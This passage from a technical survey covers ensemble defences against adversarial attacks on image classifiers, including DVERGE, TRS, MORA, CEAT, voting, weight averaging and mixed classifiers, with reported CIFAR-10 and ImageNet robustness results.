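5. Repeat with the next batch, so that the perturbed images keep up with the changing networks.

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist attacks on itself, which forces it to stop using fragile features. A DVERGE member can keep its fragile features as long as they differ from the other members'. Training three members with DVERGE takes 10.5 hours, about the same as the 11.5 hours for adversarial training.

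The results depend heavily on the budget for making x′ⱼ. With three members, raising this training budget from 0.03 to 0.07 increased black-box accuracy from 4.2% to 53.2% at a test budget of 0.03, and reduced clean accuracy from 92.9% to 91.4%. With five members, a training budget of 0.07 left one pair highly vulnerable to transferred attacks, as 79% of the perturbations made against the second member also fooled the fourth. Yang and colleagues therefore used 0.05 for the larger ensembles.

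DVERGE reduced transfer between ensemble members. In its three-member ensemble, only 3% to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one member also fooled another at a budget of 0.03. The rate was 60% to 70% for ADP, and more than 80% between two of the three members of the GAL ensemble. Yet a white-box PGD attack on the whole DVERGE ensemble, at the same budget, found perturbations that fooled it on nearly every image, leaving an average accuracy of 2.2% over three training runs.

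### TRS: different gradients and smaller ones

*TRS* penalises both the absolute cosine similarity between each pair of members' gradients and the largest gradients that a search can find near each training image. Training takes a lot of compute because it combines GAL's double differentiation with that search.

The first reported robustness was 50.5% under PGD at a budget of 0.01, as noted in the last section. *TRS* also reports better results than ADP, GAL and DVERGE against a range of white-box attacks. *LOTOS* (2024), a later ensemble training method, describes TRS as outperforming the earlier methods.

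### What stronger attacks found

He, Wei and colleagues had already warned in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that combining several weak defences does not necessarily produce a strong one. They attacked two defences whose parts were designed to work together, and a third that combined three unrelated detectors of adversarial examples. An attacker who knew the design could defeat each of the three defences with small perturbations. None of them had members trained to be diverse in the way ADP's are, so the result left open whether such training would help.

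ADP proved much less accurate under a more thorough attack than first reported. Pang and colleagues had attacked it with ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. In ten steps of that size, a pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the allowed range only if every step moves it in the same direction, so the attack could hardly correct a wrong step. Yang and colleagues retrained ADP and attacked it with 50 steps, each a fifth of the budget, from five random starts. At a budget of 0.01, accuracy was 9.3%, compared with the 48.4% first reported.

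ADP also showed a sign of gradient masking. With eight members and a budget of 0.02, its accuracy was 4.9% under the white-box attack but 0.4% under black-box transfer. A white-box attacker can also use the black-box perturbations, so the white-box attack must have missed many that fool the ensemble. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke ADP and a dozen other published defences, using attacks adapted to each one.

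### MORA: changing the members' weights during the attack

*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) gives two reasons why standard attacks make such ensembles look more robust than they are. Averaging probabilities can mask the gradients of very confident members, and gradients trained to point in different directions partly cancel when the attack adds them up.

An attacker can also succeed by fooling only a minority of the members. Yu and colleagues found that fooling three of eight members was usually enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities. Suppose that three members give the same wrong class a probability of 0.99, and the other five give the correct class 0.55. The probabilities then add up to at least 2.97 for the wrong class and at most 2.78 for the correct one.

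MORA, short for model-reweighing attack, therefore concentrates on the members where a small push would change the ensemble's output most. At every step, it gives member m the weight

λₘ = s_r (1 + s_y − s_r) / (τM) if the member is still right, and 0 if it is wrong

where M is the number of members, y is the correct class and r is the wrong class that the member rates highest. The values s_y and s_r are the member's probabilities for the two classes after dividing its logits by a constant τ, which Yu and colleagues set to 5. The formula measures how fast the ensemble's margin shrinks as the member's logit for r rises. Leaving out the constant τM, a member with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 gets a weight of 0.44, one with 0.90 and 0.10 gets 0.18, and one with 0.99 and 0.01 gets only 0.02.

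The attack then sums the members' logits using these weights. It divides this sum and the ensemble's own output by their respective margins, so that large logits don't make the gradient vanish, and mixes the two. The mixture goes into the cross-entropy loss, and the rest of the attack is PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size. Working with logits avoids the hidden gradients, and the weights direct the attack away from members that are already wrong or very hard to fool. Without the weights, the attack improved faster at first but made little progress after about ten steps.

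The table gives Yu and colleagues' results at a budget of 0.01. "Nominal" is the accuracy they list for each defence under its own kind of evaluation. The MORA results are for the strongest version of the attack, which also targets each wrong class in turn.

| Method | Members | Clean | Nominal | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 92.88% | 29.12% | 5.98% | 0.98% | 0.34% |
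| ADP | 8 | 93.48% | 20.20% | 9.22% | 3.94% | 1.32% |
| GAL | 3 | 89.41% | 19.48% | 8.13% | 0.85% | 0.51% |
| GAL | 8 | 92.45% | 56.31% | 53.39% | 37.46% | 27.44% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 91.99% | 47.42% | 44.49% | 30.58% | 25.26% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.65% | 59.63% | 59.13% | 56.71% | 55.57% |
| TRS (retrained) | 3 | 70.02% | 19.71% | 14.01% | 8.46% | 7.60% |
| TRS (retrained) | 8 | 73.01% | 23.64% | 18.02% | 16.51% | 15.64% |

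ADP and the small GAL ensemble lose all their robustness. AutoAttack alone would have shown this, but it overestimates the robustness of the eight-member GAL ensemble by ten points, and MORA used less than a third as many steps as AutoAttack.

The TRS rows are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues had no trained TRS networks to download, so they trained their own with the official code. Even plain PGD reduced the three-member version's accuracy to 14%, far below the 50.5% first reported, and its clean accuracy was poor. Either the original result is hard to reproduce or the retraining went wrong, so MORA's figures don't show how robust the original networks were.

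The eight-member DVERGE ensemble loses only about four points to MORA at this budget. Yu and colleagues suggest that it holds up because its members train on adversarial examples, even if those come from other members. But MORA reduces its accuracy to 16.94% at a budget of 0.02 and to 2.34% at 0.03. Summing logits instead of probabilities makes the ensemble somewhat harder to attack, but its accuracy at 0.03 is still only 4.42%.

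### Three, five or eight members

*Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2023) reprints accuracies from the DVERGE experiments. Its table lists black-box accuracy at a budget of 0.03 beside white-box accuracy at 0.01, which makes the two look more alike than they are. The first two columns below separate them. The last column and the row for adversarial training come from Yang and colleagues, who averaged three training runs. Where the two sources overlap, they differ by at most 2.6 points. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent for ensembles of three, five and eight members.

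| Training | Black-box, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 2.1 / 3.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| ADP | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.6 / 11.8 / 12.0 | 0.0 / 0.1 / 2.5 |
| GAL | 39.7 / 32.4 / 22.4 | 11.4 / 31.7 / 37.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 / 0.9 |
| DVERGE | 53.2 / 57.2 / 63.6 | 40.0 / 48.9 / 57.9 | 2.2 / 5.2 / 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 73.2 / 73.8 / 74.9 | 69.1 / 69.6 / 70.9 | 48.2 / 48.5 / 48.9 |

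The white-box attack was 50-step PGD with five random starts. The black-box test used 30 perturbed versions of each image, generated by attacking ordinary ensembles. An image counted as correct only if the target classified all 30 versions correctly.

DVERGE improves in every column as members are added. MORA confirms the white-box trend at 0.01, where DVERGE scores 25.3%, 39.5% and 55.6% for the three sizes. GAL's white-box accuracy rises with size, but its black-box accuracy falls by almost half. Ordinary ensembles gain almost nothing from more members, and adversarially trained ones gain very little.

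The black-box figures are for an attacker who doesn't copy the defence. Yang and colleagues also made the perturbations against separate ensembles trained by the same method as the target. This lowered the accuracy of eight-member DVERGE at 0.03 from 65.0% to 32.0%, and that of eight-member GAL from 21.7% to 5.4%.

Adding members also lengthens training, because every DVERGE member trains on images from all the others. Cai and colleagues measured 13.5 hours for three members and 49.3 for eight. Their own method gives one ResNet-20 two copies of each of its 19 convolution layers. Choosing one copy per layer gives 2¹⁹ (524,288) possible networks that share weights. Each training step picks three of these networks at random and trains them on each other's perturbed images, as in DVERGE. After training, Cai and colleagues keep one network and discard the rest. Training takes 10.9 hours, and the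 network has 88.3% clean accuracy and 75.4% black-box accuracy at 8/255.

That is better than eight-member DVERGE in the black-box test, but little of the robustness comes from diversity. A ResNet-20 trained only on perturbed images made from itself already had a black-box accuracy of 69.8%. Sharing layers raised this to 70.3%, and learning from other networks' weaknesses raised it to 75.4%.

In these experiments, training for diversity alone has always given much less robustness to white-box attacks than adversarial training. At a budget of 0.01, an eight-member DVERGE ensemble has 55.6% accuracy under MORA, while an ensemble of eight adversarially trained members has 70.9% under PGD. At 0.03 the figures are 2.3% and 48.9%. The comparison favours adversarial training because PGD is a weaker attack than MORA, but a gap of more than 46 points is too large for that to explain. DVERGE does have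 higher clean accuracy than the adversarially trained ensemble, at 91.1% compared with 79.4%. It also resists small black-box perturbations better, with 85.2% accuracy compared with 78.2% at a budget of 0.01.

### Adding diversity to adversarial training

All four methods can also use adversarially perturbed training images. Pang and colleagues reported that adding ADP to PGD-based adversarial training raised accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2% at a budget of 0.02. Their baseline was weak, though, since the three-member adversarially trained ensemble in the DVERGE experiments scored 59.2% at the same budget against a stronger attack.

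Kariyappa and Qureshi combined GAL with training on adversarial examples made against other, fixed networks. Accuracy under a momentum-based black-box attack with a perturbation size of 0.03 rose from 66.5% to 74.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.9% to 84.7%.

Yang and colleagues added the DVERGE loss to the adversarial training loss, which raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. With three members, clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 81.4%, and white-box accuracy at perturbation size 0.03 fell from 48.2% to 44.1%. With eight, clean accuracy rose from 79.4% to 85.0%, and white-box accuracy fell from 48.9% to 40.8%. A network this small has limited capacity, and the capacity it uses for diverse fragile features is not available for robust ones.

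MORA shows the same pattern. Adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles of three, five and eight members kept 42.65%, 40.75% and 39.35% accuracy at 0.03, each within 2.5 points of its nominal figure. Yu and colleagues conclude that larger ensembles can harm robustness. But clean accuracy rose at the same time, from 83.78% to 86.69%. Yang and colleagues had already traced this effect to the DVERGE loss, which has one term for every other member and so increasingly outweighs the adversarial loss as the ensemble grows. When they halved its weight for eight members, clean accuracy fell and robustness to large perturbations rose. Adding members may therefore not harm robustness in itself.

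### Collaborative ensemble adversarial training

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, take a different approach with collaborative ensemble adversarial training, or CEAT. When two members of a three-member ensemble disagree about an image, the third one tends to decide the outcome. CEAT makes the third member train harder on exactly those images. For member a, with b and c as the other two, the loss is

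CE(fₐ(x′), y) + λ e^(λ|h_b(x) − h_c(x)|) ‖fₐ(x) − y‖² + μ e^(μ|h_b(x′) − h_c(x′)|) ‖fₐ(x′) − fₐ(x)‖²

Here x′ is an input altered to attack the whole ensemble, fₐ is member a's list of probabilities, and h_b and h_c are the probabilities that members b and c give to the correct class. CE is the cross-entropy loss, and y in the second term is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The second term raises clean accuracy, the third keeps the member's output steady under attack, and nothing in the loss rewards the members for being different. With μ at 5, complete disagreement between b and c multiplies the third term by e⁵, about 148.

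Li and colleagues compared CEAT with adversarially trained versions of the earlier methods, using three ResNet-20s and a budget of 0.031:

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 34.70% |
| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| CEAT without its two extra terms | 85.51% | 56.36% | not given |
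| CEAT, λ = 1, μ = 5 | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |

With λ = 5 and μ = 1, CEAT instead reaches 89.14% clean accuracy and 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack. Using three members with different architectures, or four with the same architecture, raises accuracy under AutoAttack only to about 53%.

The most informative row is the one without the extra terms, which shows plain adversarial training where each member has its own optimiser and learns from attacks on the whole ensemble. Under PGD, it beats all four diversity methods by more than seven points, and the CEAT terms add only about three more. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because ADP, GAL and TRS used one optimiser for all members and DVERGE trained on attacks against individual members. An AutoAttack figure for the plain ensemble would also have been useful, since PGD can make a defence look more robust than it is.

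Li and colleagues also added CEAT's terms to the four older methods. All became more robust, reaching between 42.97% and 47.26% under AutoAttack, but none matched the 51.75% CEAT reached without a diversity loss. Other recent methods also rely more on adversarial examples. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes one that trains against various publicly available models, and another that uses weaker attacks to save time and encourages diversity in the hidden layers.

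## Averaging or voting among adversarially trained models

Combining adversarially trained networks usually raises both clean and robust accuracy, but only by a few points. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, trained five ResNet-18s one after another on CIFAR-10. Going from one network to all five raised clean accuracy from 81.34% to 86.16% and accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 51.92% to 54.42%. Running five networks takes five times the computation, so the fair comparison is with a single network about five times as large.

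### What each rule does with a badly fooled member

An ensemble can add up its members' logits, average their probabilities, take a majority vote or follow its most confident member. These rules differ most when an attack fools one member with high confidence. Suppose there are two classes and three members. Two members have logits of 2 for the correct class and 0 for the wrong one, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.88. The attack has pushed the third member's logits to 0 and 10.

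| Rule | Correct class | Wrong class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logits | 4 | 10 | Wrong |
| Average probability | 0.59 | 0.41 | Correct |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | Correct |
| Most confident member | 0.88 | 0.99995 | Wrong |

Logits have no upper limit, so when they are averaged, one member can outweigh any number of others. Averaging probabilities limits each member's influence, because a probability can't exceed 1. With three members, one that is completely fooled overturns the average only if the other two's margins over the wrong class add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 1.52. If the two correct members each had logits of 1 and 0 instead, their margins would add up to 0.92 and the average would be wrong, but the vote would still be right.

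Voting has the opposite weakness, because it ignores confidence. If two of three members narrowly prefer the wrong class and the third is almost certain of the correct one, voting picks the wrong class even though averaging would pick the correct one.

### The 2020 voting study

Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, encountered the problem with logits when they combined three CIFAR-10 networks, trained with the original PGD-based method, TRADES and a TRADES variant called MART. Summing the logits gave 51.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, worse than the 54.86% of MART alone. On the perturbed images from that attack, the TRADES and MART networks were still right 65.5% and 66.8% of the time, but the PGD-trained network was right only 48.8% of the time, and its logits pulled the sum towards the wrong class. A majority vote of the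 same three networks reached 57.3%.

Summing logits sometimes worked better than voting. Three TRADES networks with different random seeds had 56.4% accuracy under attack when Devvrit and colleagues summed their logits, and 54.9% when the networks voted. A single network had 54.08%. The attacks on the two ensembles were not identical, but it makes sense that summing works better when no member is much weaker than the rest.

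A vote outputs only a label, so it has no gradient for an attack to follow. The usual workaround is to attack the sum of the members' logits and hope that the perturbation also fools the vote. Devvrit and colleagues designed a more direct attack. Among the members that still classify the image correctly, it picks the one with the lowest probability for the correct class and takes a gradient step against that member alone. It repeats this until the vote is wrong. Against a vote among models trained with TRADES, MART and PGD, AutoAttack left 65.22% accuracy when it used the summed logits and 57.32% when it used the weakest member, so the first attack alone would have overestimated robustness by about eight points. Devvrit and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four parts, after finding that the other two fooled just one more image in a sample of 1,000.

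Devvrit and colleagues also looked for the best three networks in a pool of seven, which allows 35 combinations. Because attacking every combination is slow, they divided about 4,500 images among the seven networks and perturbed each image by attacking the network assigned to it. A combination's score was the number of perturbed images that at least two of its three members classified correctly. This score takes little compute and reflects both robustness and transfer, but it leaves out perturbations designed to fool two members at once. To check the ranking, they then attacked the votes of all 35 combinations. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was about 0.5, and in each of three runs the best combination had one of the top three scores.

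The table compares several voting ensembles with the best single model in each. AWP, HE and SAT are additions to the basic training methods. The stated attack budget is 0.03, slightly below 8/255.

| Members | Best member, AutoAttack | Vote, weakest-member AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES × 3 | 54.08% | 54.90% | 0.8 |
| TRADES × 2, PGD | 54.08% | 56.03% | 2.0 |
| TRADES, MART, PGD | 54.86% | 57.32% | 2.5 |
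| TRADES-AWP, PGD+HE, PGD | 57.60% | 59.84% | 2.2 |
| TRADES+SAT, PGD+HE, PGD | 54.65% | 59.20% | 4.6 |

The PGD-trained network is the weakest in the pool, with 46.94% accuracy alone, yet it belongs to the best combination. Devvrit and colleagues attribute such gains to the different training losses, which they expect to produce different decision boundaries. To support this, they measured the cosine between the perturbations that the same attack makes against two networks. It was about 0.2 between PGD and each of the other methods, and nearly 0.5 between two TRADES networks. But it was also only 0.24 between two PGD networks with different seeds. PGD-trained networks seem to differ from each other almost as much as from networks trained with other methods, so the training loss may not fully explain the gains.

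The study's main results cover only robust accuracy, so they don't show whether voting also improved clean accuracy.

### Following the most confident member

A majority vote among three models fails when only one of them is right. A rule that always picked the best member would succeed in that case, and it could never do worse than the vote, because a correct majority always includes at least one correct member. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Synergy-of-Experts* and try to approximate such a rule, which is difficult because identifying the best member requires knowing the correct label.

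Their method, SoE, gives each network a second output that estimates how much probability the network has assigned to the correct class. At test time, the ensemble uses the prediction of the member with the highest estimate. In training, each perturbed image should go mainly to the member that already handles it best, so that the members specialise. For losses ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, SoE minimises

−σ log Σⱼ exp( −ℓⱼ / σ )

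which is a smooth version of the smallest loss. If three members have losses of 0.2, 1 and 2 and σ is 0.25, the first member receives 96% of the weight in the update. Training starts with perturbations made against individual members. A second phase attacks the whole system, and each attack step targets the member that is most confident at that moment. This finds perturbations that fool every member even though none of them is the worst case for any single one.

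Cui and colleagues tested SoE on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against adversarially trained versions of the diversity methods. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, SoE had 47.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 41.1% for DVERGE and 40.8% for ADP. An adaptive attack that also targeted the confidence estimates reduced SoE to 45.6%. Its clean accuracy was 80.2%, about the same as DVERGE's but five points below ADP's. The baselines did not include an ordinary average of adversarially trained networks. In the DVERGE experiments, such ensembles of the same small ResNet-20s had 48.2% to 48.9% accuracy under a similar attack, with 77% to 79% clean accuracy. Any advantage SoE has over an ordinary average therefore seems to be in clean accuracy.

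Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, provide a harsher test of relying on confidence. They evaluated ensembles of eight ResNet-20s by averaging probabilities and by taking each class's highest probability from any member, which always gives the same prediction as the member with the highest top probability. For the six existing ensemble methods they tested, switching from averaging to this second rule changed clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most about two points, but made most of the ensembles much weaker under AutoAttack at 8/255. GAL's accuracy under attack fell from 36.76% to 9.26%, SoE's from 32.68% to 18.37%, and DVERGE's from 39.20% to 35.15%. The second rule isn't quite SoE's own, which uses the separate confidence estimate, but the results show how much one confidently wrong member can reduce robustness when the other members can't outweigh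 it.

### iGAT: training on attacks against the whole ensemble

Deng and Mu also try to prove that an ensemble of two networks makes fewer errors than one. Their theorem concerns "ambiguous pairs", which are two inputs that lie close together but have different labels. On average over such pairs, and over the choice of networks, two networks combined by averaging or by the maximum rule have a strictly lower error rate than one. The main assumptions are:

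- The networks are multilayer perceptrons (plain, fully connected networks), with limits on the curvature of their loss and on two quantities computed from their weights.
- With a probability of at least 42.5%, a network labels one input of the pair correctly with a score of at least 0.5 + 1/J, where J is a constant above 2, and wrongly gives the other input the same label with a lower score.
- When a network is wrong, no class other than the predicted and correct ones takes more than an equal share of the remaining probability.

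Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the first input and 0.4 on the second, and another network does the reverse. Each network misclassifies one input, but their average gives the correct class a probability of 0.65 on both.

The theorem is a weak argument for ensembles as a defence. Its error rate is for fixed inputs, so it doesn't account for an attacker who searches for a perturbation that fools the combination. It also covers only ensembles of two members, and it compares them with a single network from the same family rather than one with twice the capacity.

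The training method, called iGAT (interactive global adversarial training), starts with an ensemble that some other method has already trained:

1. Attack the combined output with PGD to make new perturbed images.
2. For each image, rank the members by the probability they give to the correct class.
3. Choose one member at random to train on that image, with each rank twice as likely as the next one down. With eight members, the highest-ranked gets the image 50.2% of the time and the lowest-ranked 0.4%.
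4. When the ensemble is wrong, add a penalty on the highest probability that any member gives to any class. This discourages confident mistakes.
5. Add these two terms to the loss of the original method and continue training.

The table gives the accuracy, before and after iGAT, of ensembles of eight ResNet-20s that average their probabilities. Each accuracy is a mean over five runs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. CLDL is a later diversity method that uses both predictions and gradients.

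| Starting ensemble | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 82.14 → 84.96% | 35.53 → 40.36% | 60.46 → 60.17% | 17.37 → 17.88% |
| CLDL | 84.15 → 85.05% | 37.04 → 37.14% | 58.09 → 59.63% | 15.52 → 14.36% |
| DVERGE | 85.12 → 85.48% | 39.20 → 39.48% | 63.09 → 63.14% | 17.27 → 18.59% |
| SoE | 82.19 → 81.05% | 32.68 → 34.50% | 62.60 → 63.19% | 15.90 → 16.16% |

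Deng and Mu report relative improvements of up to 17%. The largest was for ADP under PGD, where accuracy rose from 39.63% to 46.27%, or 6.6 points. When they assigned images to members at random, ADP still reached 42.60%, so a little under half of the gain doesn't depend on the ranking. For the other three ensembles, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by less than two points. The best AutoAttack result, 40.36%, is well below the 51.75% that Li and colleagues later obtained with CEAT and only three ResNet-20s.

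### Averaging weights instead of outputs

Averaging the members' weights produces a single network, which takes no more compute to run than one member. The most common version, already used in leading single models, averages successive states of one network during training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) keep 99.5% of the running average at each update and add 0.5% of the current weights, so the average mostly reflects the last few hundred updates.

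Averaging a model's weights over the course of training raises the highest robust accuracy it reaches, but doesn't prevent robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues. According to *MEAT* (2024), robust accuracy then falls as fast as it does without averaging, because nearly all the averaged models have overfitted by that stage. *MEAT* proposes using the median of the weights instead.

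Averaging the weights of separately trained networks usually fails. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x. The first unit's input and output weights are both 1, and the second unit's are both −1. Swapping the two units doesn't change the function, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks makes every weight 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Large networks have an enormous number of such rearrangements, and training from two random starting points will almost never lead to the same one.

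The condition for averaging to work is called linear mode connectivity. As *Self-Soupervision* (2026) defines it, two sets of weights θ_A and θ_B satisfy it if, for every λ from 0 to 1,

acc( (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B ) ≥ (1 − λ) acc(θ_A) + λ acc(θ_B)

The known cases are few, and the networks in them share a starting point. They don't need to share a training objective.

In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) combine robustness to different norms using a "model soup", a weighted average of the weights of several fine-tuned networks. They adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for one norm, then fine-tuned copies of it for ten epochs on each of the others. Changing the mixing proportions shifts the soup's robustness smoothly from one norm to another without further training. The best soup had 42.0%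 robust accuracy, counting an image as robust only if it survived all three attacks (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1). Training on all three attacks together gave 47.2%, about five points higher.

Some model soups, which average the weights of several networks, were more robust than any of the networks they combined. On CIFAR-10, the soup with the highest ℓ∞ robustness gave 90% weight to the ℓ∞ network and 10% to its ℓ2 version. The gain was small, and it was measured with 40-step APGD instead of full AutoAttack.

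On ImageNet, mixing a robust vision transformer with a copy fine-tuned on clean images trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy in the same smooth way, without the retraining that TRADES requires. One soup of four such networks had 82.49% clean accuracy, compared with 76.88% for the robust network. Averaging the four networks' outputs gave 81.31% and takes four times as long to run. However, Croce and colleagues tuned the soup's proportions on labelled images but weighted the four outputs equally. The comparison doesn't include accuracy under attack, so the soup may have gained clean accuracy by losing robustness.

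*Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) joins an ℓ∞ network and a separately trained ℓ1 network. It trains a curved path between their weights instead of averaging them directly, and networks along this path should be robust to both types of attack. This makes a shared starting point less necessary but requires another round of adversarial training.

### One larger network for the same computation

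In Zhang and colleagues' method, MRBoost, each new ResNet-18 starts from the previous one's weights and trains on images perturbed to fool the ensemble so far, including the new member. They compare MRBoost with two controls of about the same size. The first is five ResNet-18s trained jointly as one model, and the second is a single ResNet-152, which has slightly more parameters than the five together.

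| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| First MRBoost network alone | 81.34% | 51.92% |
| Two MRBoost networks | 84.97% | 52.97% |
| Five MRBoost networks | 86.16% | 54.42% |
| Five ResNet-18s trained jointly | 82.61% | 51.73% |
| One ResNet-152 | 82.67% | 52.32% |

The boosted ensemble beats the larger network by 3.5 points on clean images and 2.1 under attack. Most of the improvement in clean accuracy comes from the second member. The same five networks trained jointly do no better under attack than one of them alone, so the gain depends on how the members are trained as well as on how many there are. Zhang and colleagues say longer training didn't improve the large models. But they didn't report AutoAttack results for the ensemble, and they trained all the models on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. A large network is at a disadvantage with so little data, because adversarial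 training overfits easily.

Synthetic images have since changed the comparison. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss to

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. With good synthetic images, the most efficient plan increases N and D at about the same rate. Poor images limit the benefit, a point that *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also stresses. An ensemble spends its extra computation on repeating the same N and D. It can gain only by cancelling errors that differ between members.

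Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the older network, which has 267 million. Running three of the smaller networks would therefore take slightly less computation than running the older one. Together, the three would have to gain 2.1 points to match the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network. The three TRADES networks in the voting study gained 0.8 points by voting and 2.3 by summing logits, so a gain of that size is plausible but far from certain.

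Robust accuracy also has a limit that no combination rule can overcome. The fitted curves level off at about 90%. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 perturbed images that fooled the largest network. Assuming they would have recognised all the others, their average accuracy on the full set was 90.46%. The attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted.

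Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report the closest figures to a comparison at equal compute. They trained two vision transformers, ViT-B/2 and the larger ViT-L/2, with TRADES and synthetic images. The training compute below is relative to the first row and calculated from the training speeds they report.

| CIFAR-10 network | Epochs | Training cost | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
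|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 1 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 3 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 16 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last network beats the RobustBench leader by 2.1 points on clean images and 1.3 under attack. On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 has 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy, while the RobustBench leader has 75.22% and 42.67%. That removes almost half of the 16-point clean accuracy gap between the standard and robust models without an ensemble. Lowering the TRADES parameter β from 5 to 2 also raised ViT-B/2's clean accuracy from 93.39% to 95.21% and left its robust accuracy almost unchanged.

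Training three ViT-B/2 networks for 2,000 epochs each would take as much compute as training one for 6,000, and the three would take three times as long to run. The ensemble would need to gain more than 0.6 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy to beat the longer-trained network on both measures. Earlier ensembles of weaker networks often gained more than that, but Wu and colleagues didn't test an ensemble. The 2025 CEAT experiments don't settle the question either, since they mainly compare ensembles of three small networks with each other.

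## Mixing a standard model with a robust one at a fixed weight

Robust training lowers the clean accuracy of every member of a same-role ensemble. A mixed classifier combines a robust model with a standard one to correct the resulting mistakes. But it has only these two members, and a white-box attack almost always fools the standard one, so it is unclear whether the mixture can be robust.

A mixture can stay robust even when an attack fools the standard model, because a probability never exceeds 1. If the standard model has 40% of the weight, it can add at most 0.4 to the total for a wrong class. The mixture still predicts the correct class if the robust model, after weighting, favors that class over every other by more than 0.4.

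### From biased smoothing to a weighted average

The formula for the mixture grew out of randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the results. Anderson and Sojoudi (2022), in *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, show that noise centred on zero can't make a linear classifier more robust. Take a two-class classifier g(x) = a·x + b, where the sign of g(x) gives the class. Averaging g over noisy copies of x gives back g(x), because the noise cancels out. Anderson and Sojoudi therefore let the noise push the input in a particular direction on average. If this average push may have length γ at most, the best choice changes the score to

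g(x) + γ y(x) ‖a‖*

where y(x) is the true class, +1 or −1, and ‖a‖* is the most that a push of length 1 can change the score. For an ℓ∞ budget, that is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

The true class of a new input is unknown, so Anderson and Sojoudi use the label of the nearest training example as a stand-in, which they call a direction oracle. The formula gives the original classifier when γ is 0 and approaches a nearest-neighbour classifier as γ grows. They mention that a neural network could also serve as the oracle.

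Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, made that replacement. Nearest-neighbour classifiers get only about 35% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, while an adversarially trained ResNet can get 50% of attacked ones right. Bai and colleagues also extended the formula to more than two classes, in three steps:

1. They gave each class i its own score, gᵢ + γ hᵢ ‖∇gᵢ‖*, where gᵢ and hᵢ are the outputs of the standard and robust models for that class. The gradient takes the place of a.
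2. They divided this score by 1 + γ‖∇gᵢ‖*. Otherwise, a class with a large gradient could get a high score even if both models rated it low.
3. They replaced the gradient's length with a general factor Rᵢ and tested four versions of it. Three used gradients in some way, and the fourth was simply the constant 1.

The constant worked best. Gradients were meant to show how far to trust each model, but a gradient describes a model only at the input itself. A fragile model can have a small gradient there and a large one elsewhere within the budget, and an attacker can look for points where the gradient is misleadingly small. A constant also saves computing gradients for every prediction. With Rᵢ = 1 and α = γ/(1 + γ), the score becomes

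fᵢ(x) = (1 − α) gᵢ(x) + α hᵢ(x)

which is a plain weighted average, with no noise or gradients left in it.

### Why the mixture uses probabilities

The outputs gᵢ and hᵢ could be logits or probabilities. As in a same-role ensemble, adding logits would let one badly fooled member outweigh the other, while mixing probabilities limits the fooled member's influence.

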